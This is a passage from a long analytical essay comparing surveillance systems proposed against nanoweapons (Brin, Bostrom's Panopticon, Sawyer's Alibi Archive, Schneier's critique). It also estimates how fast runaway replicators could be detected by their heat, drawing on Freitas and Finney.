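Any system able to stop a nanoweapon would give great power to the people who run it, so it matters who they are. The proposals differ on who collects the recordings, who may look at them and when, and who can act on what they see. Under secret state surveillance, the government collects the recordings, looks at them whenever it likes, and acts on what it sees. Brin would keep the cameras but let everyone look at the recordings.

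### Brin's two cities

*The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of Brin's 1998 book, describes two cities of the near future. Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first city, the cameras send their pictures to Police Central, where officers scan them for disorder, or perhaps for unwelcome opinions. In the second, Brin's transparent society, anyone can call up any camera on a wristwatch television. A woman out late checks that nobody is waiting round the next corner. An officer arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because she knows that many people may be watching. The second city bans cameras from some indoor places but not from police headquarters, where any citizen can watch bookings, arraignments and the camera control room.

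Brin thinks these are the only two cities possible, because cameras will spread whatever the law says. The trend began about a decade before his book, when the English town of King's Lynn installed sixty remote-controlled cameras at known trouble spots. He reports that crime in and near the covered zones fell to a seventieth of its former level, and that Britain soon had more than 300,000 such cameras. By the end of 1997, the price of a camera disguised as a household object had dropped from $2,500 to $399. Brin expected privacy laws to bind ordinary people while the rich, the police and a skilled elite got around them. He quoted the novelist Robert Heinlein's line that the chief effect of such laws is to "make the bugs smaller". His forecast that cameras would multiply has held up well. The crime figures are weaker evidence, since some offenders may have moved to streets without cameras.

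Brin also argues that criticism is the only cure people have found for error, and that leaders hate it more than anyone. Science works because rivals try to demolish each theory, and he thinks free societies work because journalists, lawyers and angry citizens criticize governments in the same way. A ruler who controls the flow of information escapes this criticism. If Brin had to choose between privacy and accountability, he would keep accountability, because he thinks privacy comes from liberty, which itself depends on accountability.

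Brin hopes to avoid the choice, and he uses a restaurant to explain how. Diners can talk privately in a crowded room because anyone who stares or leans over to listen risks the embarrassment of getting caught. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole and watch without being seen. Brin concludes that people who can see each other can better protect their privacy, though he accepts that they would have less of it. When the technology writer Tim Lee criticised the idea in *Transparency Isn't A Substitute For Privacy* (2008), Brin replied in the comments that privacy would be "more narrowly defined" but that people could better defend what was left.

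Brin calls homes in the second city sacrosanct, which leaves a large gap in its safeguard against nanoweapons. A person with an unrestricted nanofactory would work at home. The cameras on the lamp posts would show somebody carrying in groceries and, some days later, perhaps carrying out a weapon. Brin asks when citizens should allow cameras indoors, and what would protect people against peeping Toms or police spies who fly wasp-sized drones through open windows. He lists these among ten thousand decisions citizens would have to argue out. Most of the system's value against nanoweapons depends on what they decide about indoor cameras. The restaurant is also a poor model for the apocalyptic residual, since someone willing to die is unlikely to worry about embarrassment.

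### What openness could do about dangerous technology

Brin uses the phrase "small kills all" for the problem of weapons that small groups could use to devastate a society. He has often raised it with American security agencies, according to the Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, a summary of a seminar he gave. He says Chinese intellectuals argue that only a hierarchical society can deal with the problem, because without central control nobody will catch the anomaly that kills everyone. Brin grants that hierarchies are stable but objects that they govern badly, because people at the bottom can't correct people at the top. He estimates that 90 percent of a society's error detection happens between equals who check each other, which he calls reciprocal accountability. The percentage is a guess, and the summary gives no source for it.

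Sousveillance, or watching from below, is the part of this scheme that protects citizens from officials. Brin thinks a society that practised it thoroughly would be safe from a Big Brother, but that 51 percent of its voters could still openly decide to suppress the other 49 percent. His remedy is for a society that sees everything to despise nosiness above all other faults, so that bystanders side with the person who says "mind your own business". This would require an unusual combination of habits, since citizens would have to watch closely enough to notice a neighbour building a weapon but be polite enough to ignore everything else the neighbour did.

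Brin's 2006 essay for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's task force, "Singularities and Nightmares", discusses such weapons as part of a range of possible futures. Humanity might destroy itself, become a wiser society, make a technological leap that people today would find repellent, or retreat to a traditional order that discourages change. *Singularity visions* (2009), a blog post introducing Brin as a guest writer, reports his view that some such leap is likely but not inevitable, and that nobody can know its exact nature. This uncertainty is partly why he prefers open criticism to a fixed plan. In a talk published by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies as *CReST Bold Ideas Seminar* (2013), he asked how many errors of statecraft came from leaders who had excluded criticism. He named anticipation, resilience and accountability as people's tools for coping with change.

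The futurist Jamais Cascio, who debated Joy in April 2000, made a similar argument against him. In *Open the Future*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that it would be a tragic mistake to save humanity by restricting powerful technologies to an elite. As evidence, he cited secret bioweapons laboratories and hidden nuclear programmes that had grown up under treaties meant to prevent them.

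These arguments are strongest when the danger comes from mistakes or from governments. If a laboratory planned to test a replicator without proper containment, outside critics might notice the flaw. If states opened their nanotechnology programmes to the public, each could estimate its neighbours' strength, which would remove one cause of the arms race that Treder feared. But pointing out errors would not stop someone who is deliberately building a weapon. Openness helps in that case only if somebody happens to be looking, understands what they see and can intervene in time.

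Brin's favourite example of citizens doing all of that is September 11, 2001. *DAVID BRIN's transparency page*, a guide to his writings, describes an essay in which he argued that ordinary people armed mainly with information were the most effective defenders that day. The passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned by telephone what hijackers had done with other planes, and they fought back. Their success shows how fast informed people can act without orders. But it also depended on the attackers being in the same cabin, identifiable, and stoppable with bare hands, and those conditions would rarely hold in a nanoweapon attack.

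### The Alibi Archive and the attacker who expects to die

The Canadian novelist Robert Sawyer imagined a system of constant recording with tightly restricted access. In *Hominids* (2002), Neanderthals in a parallel world each have a forearm implant that records what happens around them and transmits it to an Alibi Archive. People may consult their own recordings, but anyone else needs permission from a court, which grants it when there is an accusation to settle. The plot centers on a physicist who vanishes from a laboratory deep underground, where the rock blocks the signal, so his partner has no recording to prove that he did not kill him.

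This is an attractive trade-off for ordinary crime. No official browses through people's recordings, innocent people can clear themselves, and a person tempted to commit murder knows that the recording will lead to their conviction. Almost all of the protection comes from this deterrence.

Robert Freitas objected that records made for use after a crime do not deter attackers who expect to die committing it. The same is true of anyone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whether or not they plan to die. The archive's usefulness also depends on what the weapon does. If an attacker used a nanofactory to destroy one building, investigators could use the archive to find accomplices, trace the design and perhaps prevent a second attack. If the attacker released a replicator that spread out of control, the archive would show who was to blame, but nobody could reverse the catastrophe.

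Anyone who accepts the objection has to change three of the four answers. Somebody must look at the recordings while events are happening, so a court that waits for an accusation would act too late. No group of judges could watch billions of live feeds, so software would have to do most of the watching. The power to act has to pass from a judge who punishes completed crimes to someone who can break down a door before a crime happens. Treder's overnight factory makes this harder, since a warrant that took two days would come after the weapon had been built. The recordings could be the same in both systems.

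### The High-tech Panopticon, step by step

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon is a picture of what real-time interception would involve. It works as follows:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound.
3. Software interprets the feed as it arrives. It classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
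4. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex that operates day and night. There a "freedom officer" watches on several screens and listens through headphones.
5. The officer decides how to respond. They can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone.
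6. If the wearer carries on after repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest or the authorities may impose another penalty.

People may take off the tag only in places that other sensors already cover, which in Bostrom's description include most indoor spaces and motor vehicles. So the system would monitor people in their homes, which Brin's second city does not do. It would also make encryption useless to the wearer, because the cameras could see what was on a screen and what the wearer typed.

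To protect privacy, software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse, but the public does not, which is the main difference from Brin's control room. Citizens would have to trust that the supervisors were independent of the officers, and Bostrom's sketch does not cover who appoints the supervisors.

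Bostrom says the feasibility of intercepting an attack depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from permitted activities. He thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could already stop a considerable share of Type-1 attacks, and that such a system may soon be affordable. But building it and making it reliable would take many years, so he doubts that a government could safely wait until the weapon appeared.

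The sixth step would work badly against the attackers the system is meant to stop. Repeated warnings are a humane way to treat someone whose hobby the software has flagged, but the first warning would give an attacker with a finished weapon a reason to use it at once. An operator who took the threat seriously would be tempted to skip the warnings and send the response unit, and most of the people it visited would then be innocent.

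In a note to the paper, Bostrom describes a variant in which citizens review some of the footage. The software removes identifying details from suspicious video and sends it to 100 people chosen at random, who have a duty to watch it and vote. If at least 10 percent of them think it warrants investigation, the system forwards the full recording to the authorities. The work would be bearable if the software were selective. For example, if it flagged one person in a thousand each day, each citizen would review a recording about once every ten days.

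The vote would stop a lone officer from singling out a personal enemy, and it would show many citizens what the system looks at. But the threshold is low, because a recording goes forward even if ninety of the hundred jurors see nothing wrong. The jurors also see only what the software selects. A government could change the software to flag political meetings, and the recordings would go forward without any corrupt jurors if one in ten disliked the meeting. The variant changes who may look at recordings, but the police still decide what to do after the vote.

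### Peterson's sensors and Cowper's police

Christine Peterson, who co-wrote *Unbounding the Future*, proposed decentralised sensing as an alternative to a single central network. Many independent groups would run their own sensors, using open-source designs so that outsiders could check what each device collects. A sensor can detect a dangerous substance without recording who walked past. Her proposal is an early version of what later writers call structured transparency, which means revealing only the information needed for an agreed purpose.

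Decentralised monitoring with open sensor designs suits threats that have a clear physical signature. A radiation detector, for example, can find radioactive material without identifying anyone. Nanoweapons would be harder to detect, because they would use common elements and nobody has one to calibrate a sensor against. An attacker could also study an open design and learn what the sensor misses. A neighbourhood group that did detect a weapon would still have to call someone with the authority and equipment to seize it.

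In *Molecular Manufacturing and 21st Century Policing* (2006), another of the task force's essays, Thomas Cowper asks who would keep order once personal nanofactories were common. He starts by observing that restricting the police does not guarantee liberty, because if people feel threatened and the police do not respond, somebody else will. His example is the US-Mexico border, where citizens' groups such as the Minutemen and the American Border Patrol ran their own patrols using camera drones that the police did not then have. After September 11, the Pentagon created a command for operations inside the country, and private security companies took on more work against terrorism and fraud.

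Cowper considers each possible watcher alone and finds all of them dangerous. Soldiers train to defeat foreign armies and to kill people who stand in the way. Company guards are loyal to whoever pays them. Vigilantes care about the safety and rights of their own group, and a nanofactory could arm them like soldiers. Only the civil police swear to uphold everyone's liberties, but Cowper doubts that they could do the job alone. He also asks whether a society can safely give government so much power. He proposes a collaborative network of all the citizens, agencies and forces that can help.

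Cowper's warning about a vacuum is persuasive. A society that decided against official surveillance would still have frightened citizens with cheap cameras, and one successful attack could put the army in charge of surveillance. His proposed network is much less developed. He does not specify who would hold the recordings or who would settle a disagreement between, say, the police and a company. These rules matter because they would affect whether the network restrained the police. It would do so if they needed an independent body's agreement to search private recordings. But if every member pooled its data, the police would gain access to everything the army, the companies and the neighbours had collected, and the result would resemble Brin's first city with more cameras.

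| Design | Who collects | Who may look | When | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret state surveillance | The state | The state | At any time | The state |
| Transparent society | A public camera network | Everyone | At any time | Police, with the public watching them |
| Alibi Archive | An implant in each person | The wearer, or others with a court's permission | After an accusation | Courts |
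| High-tech Panopticon | A tag on each person | Software, then officers | Continuously | Officers and response units |
| Panopticon with a citizens' vote | A tag on each person | Software, then 100 random citizens, then the authorities | Continuously | The authorities, if ten or more citizens agree |
| Decentralised sensing | Many independent groups | The groups, with open designs that outsiders can check | When a sensor finds its target | Unspecified |
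| Collaborative policing | Police, army, companies and citizens | Unspecified | Unspecified | All of them, in cooperation |

In most of these designs, the power to act stays with the state even when others may look.

### Whether looking back gives citizens any power

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), the security technologist Bruce Schneier's main objection to Brin is that mutual disclosure works only between people who already have roughly equal power. A police officer who demands someone's identification can use it to search databases, open a record or put the person on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives the citizen no comparable power. Likewise, a patient who is told to undress would gain nothing by asking the doctor to undress first.

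Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. Suppose an officer has an exponent of 2 and a citizen an exponent of 1, and each begins with ten units of information about the other. The information is worth 100 to the officer and 10 to the citizen. If a new camera network doubles what both of them know, its value rises to 400 for the officer and 20 for the citizen, and the gap between them grows from 90 to 380. Nobody has measured such an exponent, so these numbers only illustrate why equal access need not produce equality.

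He concludes that forcing government to be open is generally good, because it narrows the difference in power between government and ordinary people, and that forcing ordinary people to be open is generally bad, because it widens that difference. He would put cameras on police officers and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and he opposes programmes that monitor everyone without a warrant.

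Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that if power multiplies the value of information, it also multiplies the value of secrecy, which elites exploit best of all. He argued that free societies have dealt with unequal power by setting elites against each other: unions against management, regulators against tycoons, lawyers against large companies. Citizens who join a campaigning organisation gain power by pooling their influence. Brin also asked who would define a dangerous elite under Schneier's one-way rule. He expected that elites would write the definition and then use every exception in it.

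A case Schneier describes helps separate the two positions. In 2005, New York police arrested seventeen-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in an elevator. A surveillance camera had filmed the shooting, and nobody disputed that he did it. Crespo said that a detective, Christopher Perino, had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer. Perino denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and Perino was charged with perjury.

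Schneier tells this story to show why citizens should be able to record officials, and Brin, who agrees on that point, took it as support for his own view. But the recording could only have an effect because Crespo had a defence lawyer who could put it into evidence, a court that would hear it, and prosecutors willing to charge a detective. In a country without them, the same recording might only have put Crespo in more danger. Brin claims that when American police arrested people for filming them, judges threw out the arrests "every time". Even if this sweeping claim is true, judges protected those people as much as cameras did.

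In a passage that Brin quotes on his blog, the novelist Peter Watts, a biologist by training, compares watching the authorities in return to a staring contest with a large territorial mammal that takes eye contact as a threat. The comparison fits an unchecked secret police better than a force that answers to courts. A system built against nanoweapons may fall somewhere between the two, since officers who believe they are preventing millions of deaths will have a strong argument for ignoring a complaint.

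Another criticism, made in *EIV. Truths to Power* (2005), part of an online study called *Pancryptics*, is that a fable in Brin's book treats seeing as all or nothing, as if everyone who looked would see the same thing. In the fable, only one person in a hundred in a kingdom can see. The sighted begin to abuse their position, until a little girl tells everyone to eat the bitter fruit that gives sight and look for themselves. Brin also suggests that fifty cameras would have settled the arguments about President Kennedy's assassination. *EIV. Truths to Power* replies that it would depend on whose cameras they were, because most of the footage might come from people with an interest in one conclusion.

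This objection is especially strong for molecular manufacturing. Most people would recognise a mugging on a camera feed, but very few could tell whether a sealed desktop appliance was making a medical device or a weapon, and those few might disagree. A million untrained viewers would do little to help detect an attack, though they could still notice an officer beating a suspect. This supports letting the public watch the police more than it supports letting them watch people's homes.

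### Whether public feeds would help attackers

If everyone could watch the cameras, the apocalyptic residual could too. A blogger responding to Schneier in *Bruce Schneier's Security Matters* called it completely unrealistic to let the public watch the surveillance apparatus, because a country's enemies could work out how it operates and avoid it. The remark is brief, but by the same reasoning an attacker could look for rooms that no camera covers, stage a harmless imitation of an attack to time the police response, or follow the movements of guards or a particular victim. Worst of all, if one person worked out how to build a nanoweapon in front of an open camera, everyone who wanted to copy it could watch.

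By Bostrom's rate of one person in a million, a worldwide public feed would have about 8,000 such viewers. The citizens' vote exposes far less, because only about one in 10,000 panels of 100 random people would include a member of the residual, and that person could not choose which recording to watch. Brin asked whether his second city should bar convicted felons from the camera network. A ban would exclude some dangerous viewers, but not a solitary attacker with a clean record.

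A defender of transparency could answer that hidden weaknesses are dangerous too. If the public can find a room without surveillance, somebody may report it before an attacker uses it, whereas a secret agency may leave it unwatched for years to avoid embarrassment. This is Brin's argument about criticism, and it is a good one where the operators can fix a fault quickly, but it does not work for a weapon design, which nobody can withdraw once others have seen it.

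Citizens can, to some extent, monitor officials without watching each other. They do not need live pictures from each other's homes to know how many people the software flagged, how often officers broke into a house, and what they found there. Schneier's rule, which calls for openness from officials, therefore suits this threat better than Brin's second city. But Brin's question about who writes the exceptions is hardest to answer here, because a monitoring agency would say, sometimes correctly, that its control room has to stay closed because the screens show dangerous work.

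Delaying publication would solve part of the problem. If attacks take days to prepare, the agency could publish its control-room recordings a year later, after blurring faces and removing anything that explained how to make a weapon. An attacker would learn little about the current system, and a court could still punish an officer who had abused it. But somebody outside the agency would need to see the originals, because the agency would decide what to remove.

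## Working out what the system must detect

Bostrom judges how hard a threat is to detect by how long it takes to prepare, how visible it is and how much it differs from lawful activity. A weapon made in a private nanofactory would be hard to catch on all three counts.

### A weapon made at home

On Treder's assumptions, manufacturing the weapon would take a day or less. Designing it might take years, but most of that work would happen on a computer. According to the Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, a chapter of an online book, engineers will probably be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can build it. In the meantime, defenders could study likely weapons and attackers could design them. Someone who copied a finished design would need only enough time to manufacture the weapon.

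The preparations would also be hard to detect. An officer watching through one of Bostrom's freedom tags would see a person load feedstock, choose a file and wait. The Foresight Institute notes that monitoring for nuclear weapons intrudes little on private life because ordinary people have no reason to trade in uranium. But monitors would have to inspect at the scale of molecules to tell a dangerous use of molecular machines from a harmless one. The Institute doubts that homes could remain "privacy fortresses", because a small building could produce a substantial amount of weaponry.

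Lawful production and weapons production would look the same from outside. They would differ in the design file and the owner's intentions. A useful detector would therefore have to read the file, examine the product or find an illegal machine.

Replicators loose in the open would be far more conspicuous, because they would give off heat.

### How much heat runaway replicators would produce

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how quickly replicators could consume the living world and how soon anyone would notice. He calls gray goo "ecophagy", meaning the eating of the ecosystem.

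He first calculated how fast replicators could consume all life on Earth if heat did not limit them. The smallest replicator he thought plausible has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and is 23 percent carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon-based machines. Growing exponentially, one replicator and its copies would reach that mass in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. Wind would take about a month to spread replicators across the globe from a single release point, but an attacker who seeded a million evenly spaced sites could cut that time to 40 minutes.

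Energy sets a tighter limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building with carbon-rich materials releases about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product, in designs not specially made to save energy. That is about five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The Earth radiates more heat into space only when it gets hotter, so the faster the replicators work, the more they warm the planet.

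In symbols, the shortest possible time for the last doubling of the population is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where E is the energy the replicators release during that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, ε is how efficiently the surface radiates (0.97), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and S is the 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts that the surface absorbs from the Sun.

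If the temperature rose to 300 kelvin, or 27°C, the Earth would radiate about 2.27 × 10¹⁷ watts. Subtracting the sunlight leaves 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts for the replicators, about 30 percent of what the Sun supplies. Freitas's figures imply a total energy of 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 megajoules for each kilogram of living matter. Dividing the energy by the power gives about 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before it, so the whole heat-limited phase takes about twice that time, which Freitas gives as roughly seven months. This phase begins when the replicators weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001 percent of all living matter, and have about 17 doublings left.

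The table converts some of Freitas's results into everyday units. Warming is measured from his starting point of 281 kelvin, which is colder than the real Earth because he left out the greenhouse effect.

| Average surface temperature | Warming | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 4°C | 19 months | 58 days | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 19°C | 116 days | 12 days | 3 hours |
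| 320 K (47°C) | 39°C | 46 days | 5 days | 67 minutes |
| 373 K (100°C) | 92°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas's main result comes from the top row. He assumed that climate scientists would immediately detect warming above a threshold near four degrees, and concluded that replicators keeping to that limit would need about 20 months to finish. The 20 months cover only the last doubling. The heat-limited phase would last more than three years if counted the same way as the seven months.

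The energy total, on the other hand, seems too high, which would overstate how much time defenders have. Drexler's 100 megajoules applies to each kilogram of finished product, and by Freitas's own estimate the finished replicators would weigh at most 23 percent of the living matter they consumed. They would build half of that mass in the last doubling. If only that half counts, the seven months shrinks to about four weeks.

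### Other places to look

Satellites might miss replicators that did not grow on vegetation. Freitas considered machines that feed on methane and dissolved carbon dioxide at the bottom of the sea. He calculated that existing instruments could detect their heat once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes worldwide, by which point they would have used less than a billionth of the available carbon. Machines that grew on bare rock would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of all life, and inspectors could find them by sampling soil.

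Airborne replicators powered by sunlight would leave much less time. In Freitas's example, they would block 1 percent of sunlight, enough for instruments to detect, after 1.85 days, and all of it about three and a half hours later. His proposed defence is a fleet of non-replicating robots, launched from a million sites, that would drag an extremely fine net through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The sky would go dark before the first sweep ended. Growth would then slow because the replicators would shade one another, and the defenders could catch up. Improved dust monitors might detect the replicators much earlier, but somebody would have to develop them and install them widely.

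The hardest case is an attacker whose replicators multiply quietly, then stop copying and start destroying. To catch them while they are still multiplying, Freitas imagined a patrol of microscopic robots that would enter every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year and spend 100 seconds in each. The patrol would need about 10²¹ robots, which together would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, roughly 0.1 percent of the world's power generation at the time. A separate patrol of 100 billion robots inside each human body could check every cell daily.

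His recommendations were more modest. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous replicators that forage for their own materials, with an exception for software simulations. Geostationary satellites would continuously monitor the Earth's surface in infrared for hot spots that develop quickly. A long-term research programme would study defences, and monitoring would expand as the technology advanced to include checks on greenhouse gases and direct sampling of land, sea and air. Apart from enforcing the moratorium, none of this requires watching people.

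### Hal Finney's objections

The programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney replied on a mailing list within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) welcomed the numbers but thought Freitas had drawn too much comfort from them. He called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes that the replicators are meant to consume the entire biosphere without anyone noticing. He argued that people would notice the loss of New York regardless of any change in global temperature, and that once the replicators had been noticed, there would be no reason for them to work slowly.

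Finney's most damaging objection is that Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules applied to designs that do not try to save energy, while an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would try hard to save it. Plants dissipate only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. If replicators needed 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would fall to about three weeks. Finney's further claim that everything would be over in minutes at Drexler's theoretical best of 0.1 megajoules goes too far, because it assumes that replicators copy themselves every second, which Freitas considered probably unachievable. At 100 seconds per copy, the process would take about two hours.

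Freitas anticipated part of this in the paper. He argued that early designs were unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes, which have been evolving for efficiency for aeons, and that nobody knew how to build a machine that needed only 0.1 megajoules. At the plants' 38 megajoules, seven months becomes a little under three months. His estimate is therefore reasonable for crude replicators, but the limit depends on poor engineering and will weaken as the engineering improves.

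Finney also objected that detecting an attack does not stop it. He found the two sides badly mismatched, because defenders could inspect every cell on the planet while attackers were less efficient than grass. By the time anyone could build such a patrol, he wrote, gray goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over". Freitas and Merkle still maintained in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that effective countermeasures should be feasible, but accepted that they would take significant effort to develop and deploy. This does not answer Finney's point about timing.

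A later idea would help the defenders more, if it is right. Freitas, in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, reported signs that building diamond atom by atom works very reliably at about 80 kelvin but may go wrong too often at room temperature. One misplaced atom can ruin a part, and a microscopic replicator has no room for spare production lines or for checking every step. If errors are that common at room temperature, diamond replicators could not reproduce in the open. Freitas asked for $30,000 to study the question, and in January 2008 the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, opened a fund to pay for the work (*Launch of NanoShield Fund*, 2008).

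This limit would not apply to a nanofactory, which could do the delicate steps in a small internal refrigerator and assemble the larger parts at room temperature. So if Freitas's suspicion is correct, the weapon that satellites could find is impossible, but people could still make weapons at home.

### What heat monitoring would miss

Most nanoweapons would never replicate in the open. They would leave the factory finished and give off no unusual heat until somebody used them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a 2004 paper in which Drexler argued that other weapons would be easier to build than self-copying machines and more likely to attract investment. If he is right, heat monitoring would cover the less likely threat.

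The heat from the factory itself would reveal little. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, making ten kilograms of small drones would take about 280 kilowatt-hours, more than an average American home uses in a week. An electricity company could notice that, but making ten kilograms of furniture in such a factory would use just as much, and an attacker could spread the work over a month. At the same rate, making a gram of toxin would take about as much energy as boiling a mug of water.

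Some weapons might be detected by their materials. The Foresight Institute suggests that desktop factories could make separating uranium isotopes as easy as 3D printing is today, but an attacker would still need uranium, which radiation detectors can sometimes find. No comparable detector exists for a drone made of carbon, hydrogen and silicon. Before it does any harm, such a drone may differ from a toy only in its software.

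### Chokepoints

The authorities could watch the few steps that every weapon-maker has to go through, instead of watching everyone. The obvious one is using a nanofactory. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, argued that a centrally controlled, self-contained factory would pose no inherent danger and that people could use it widely. Like Drexler's limited assembler system, it would make only approved products. The simplest version, described in the blog post *using nanotechnology safely* (2008), would hold a fixed set of safe designs and could not accept new ones. A more flexible machine could let people combine approved blocks into their own products, while software checked each design for stored energy, computing power and the ability to copy itself.

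Inventors would still need somewhere to test new devices. *Unbounding the Future* describes sealed laboratories where a developer in Texas could run experiments by remote control in Maine. The laboratory would promise its customers confidentiality and assure regulators that only information got out. According to the book, this would help to identify dangerous research, because anyone experimenting outside a sealed laboratory would be breaking a clear rule. But a tested weapon design is information, so a sealed laboratory would contain a dangerous prototype and still send its plans to the customer. Preventing this would require somebody to inspect the results, which would breach the promised confidentiality.

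Controls on designs would try to close that gap by scanning files for known weapons or by requiring an official signature before a factory would build anything. Controls on feedstock would track what goes into the machine. Freitas's 2006 essay describes a stronger form, the "vitamin architecture", in which a self-copying machine needs an ingredient it can get only in an artificial setting.

Commercial pressure would work against feedstock controls. An article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website assumes that nobody will mass-produce nanofactories unless they use little power and tolerate impure feedstock. Such a machine would be cheap to run in a poor village, where people have the most to gain from it, but hard to trace through the power and feedstock it uses.

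| What the authorities watch | What they could catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface, by satellite | Large populations of replicators in the open | Weapons that do not replicate outdoors |
| Restricted nanofactories | Requests for forbidden products, and tampering that the machine reports | Cracked machines, machines built from scratch, and harmful uses of approved products |
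| Sealed laboratories | Physical escapes | Weapon designs that leave as data |
| Design files | Known weapons, and unsigned designs sent to a restricted machine | New or disguised designs, and files used on an unrestricted machine |
| Feedstock | Unusual purchases of prepared materials | Machines that accept common materials, and existing stockpiles |
| People | Purchases, thefts, conversations, and the handling of an illegal machine | Work inside the machine, and anyone whose behaviour looks ordinary |

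Monitoring chokepoints has two large advantages over monitoring people. A factory's log could record exactly what the factory built, which no camera in the room could show, and it would reveal much less about the owner than filming them all day. It would still matter who could read the log, since it could show that someone had made medicine or printed a banner for a protest.

### An unrestricted machine in private hands

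Most of these controls depend on nobody having an unrestricted nanofactory. *Using nanotechnology safely* points out that a person who found a way to build unapproved products could build an unrestricted factory and hand out copies. Treder's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern* described an 84-page design by Chris Phoenix for a personal nanofactory that could rapidly make more nanofactories with minimal resources. If such a machine existed and one owner defeated its locks, anyone who could get a copy would no longer be bound by the restrictions on other machines. Unrestricted machines that governments had built for their own use would pose the same danger if somebody stole one.

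Universal surveillance is most useful at this point, because the authorities would be looking for a physical object that people carry, hide, sell and talk about. Success would still be far from certain, because an illegal machine could sit inside the case of a legal one, and its owner would appear to be doing what millions of others do. Cameras in every home would be better at catching the trade in illegal machines than at catching one careful person who already had one. Inspectors might find more illegal machines while watching fewer people if they could test machines directly, for example by checking a seal that was hard to forge. But it would be difficult to make a seal that a nanofactory could not copy.

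It would therefore make sense to secure the chokepoints before selling the first factory, and to search homes only when a machine had gone missing or sent a tampering alert. A government that waited until unrestricted copies were circulating would have to search everywhere and might still fail.

### Shields that detect and respond

If a weapon copies itself, defenders must find it quickly and also destroy the copies as fast as new ones appear. According to Freitas, to hold the number of replicators constant, the defenders' mass must be at least the replicators' mass multiplied by the time it takes to destroy one and divided by the time one takes to copy itself. If destruction takes 10 seconds and copying takes 100, the defenders need a tenth of the replicators' mass. A fixed stock of defenders that starts late will fall behind, so Freitas wanted them in position beforehand. They would also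 have to act without waiting for human approval, like Drexler's active shields.

In 2006, Freitas and Michael Vassar drafted NanoShield, a proposal for this kind of protection, for the Lifeboat Foundation. The Foundation's fund was for the thermal censorship study. At the fund's launch, the Foundation's spokesman, Philippe Van Nedervelde, said it would not pay for orbiting laser platforms or "massive utility fog curtains" in the near future. (Utility fog is a hypothetical cloud of tiny linked robots.) The Foundation lists NanoShield, now at version 0.90.2.13, among its current programmes.

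The Lifeboat Foundation's *SecurityPreserver* describes a companion programme that looks for ways to detect attacks before anyone has fully designed or planned them. At that stage there is no weapon, heat or feedstock to find, so early warning would have to come from watching people and their computers.

In late 2000, Joy told Freitas that a shield against ecophagy appeared "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". The novelist John Robert Marlow, in an article for Nanotechnology Now (2004), called Drexler's version "seemingly suicidal", though he admitted that having no alternative had troubled him. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle replied to Joy that blocking work on defences would only ensure that an attack succeeded. They noted that by 2003 Joy himself wanted to "give the good guys a head start". This is a good argument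 for doing the research, but it does not show that a finished shield would be safe to switch on.

How dangerous a shield would be depends largely on whether it could copy itself. Freitas preferred defenders that could not, which would limit the damage if they malfunctioned. Kurzweil thought self-replicating machines would still be necessary against hostile ones, according to the blog post *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*. If he is right, the shield would need the same ability that makes the weapon frightening. False alarms would also matter more than they do for a police force, because robots that patrol inside living cells might destroy the cells before anyone learned of the error.

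Whoever controlled a shield could also use it as a weapon. The Foresight Institute proposes dividing control among many separate systems that would watch for attacks and watch one another. If one misbehaved, the rest would together have enough force to stop it. The sensors would encrypt what they collected and disclose it only when it met criteria that everyone had agreed on beforehand. This is an improvement on a single shield, but the systems would have to be independent, and sensors rigged to report false data could still mislead them.

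Building the shields could start a war. The Institute wants all the major powers to deploy them at once, because a state that feared its rival was about to finish first would have a reason to attack before then. It offers "no simple answer" to this problem and admits to a "great fear" that an active shield would amount to a permanent military takeover.

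## Estimating false alarms, missed attackers and cost

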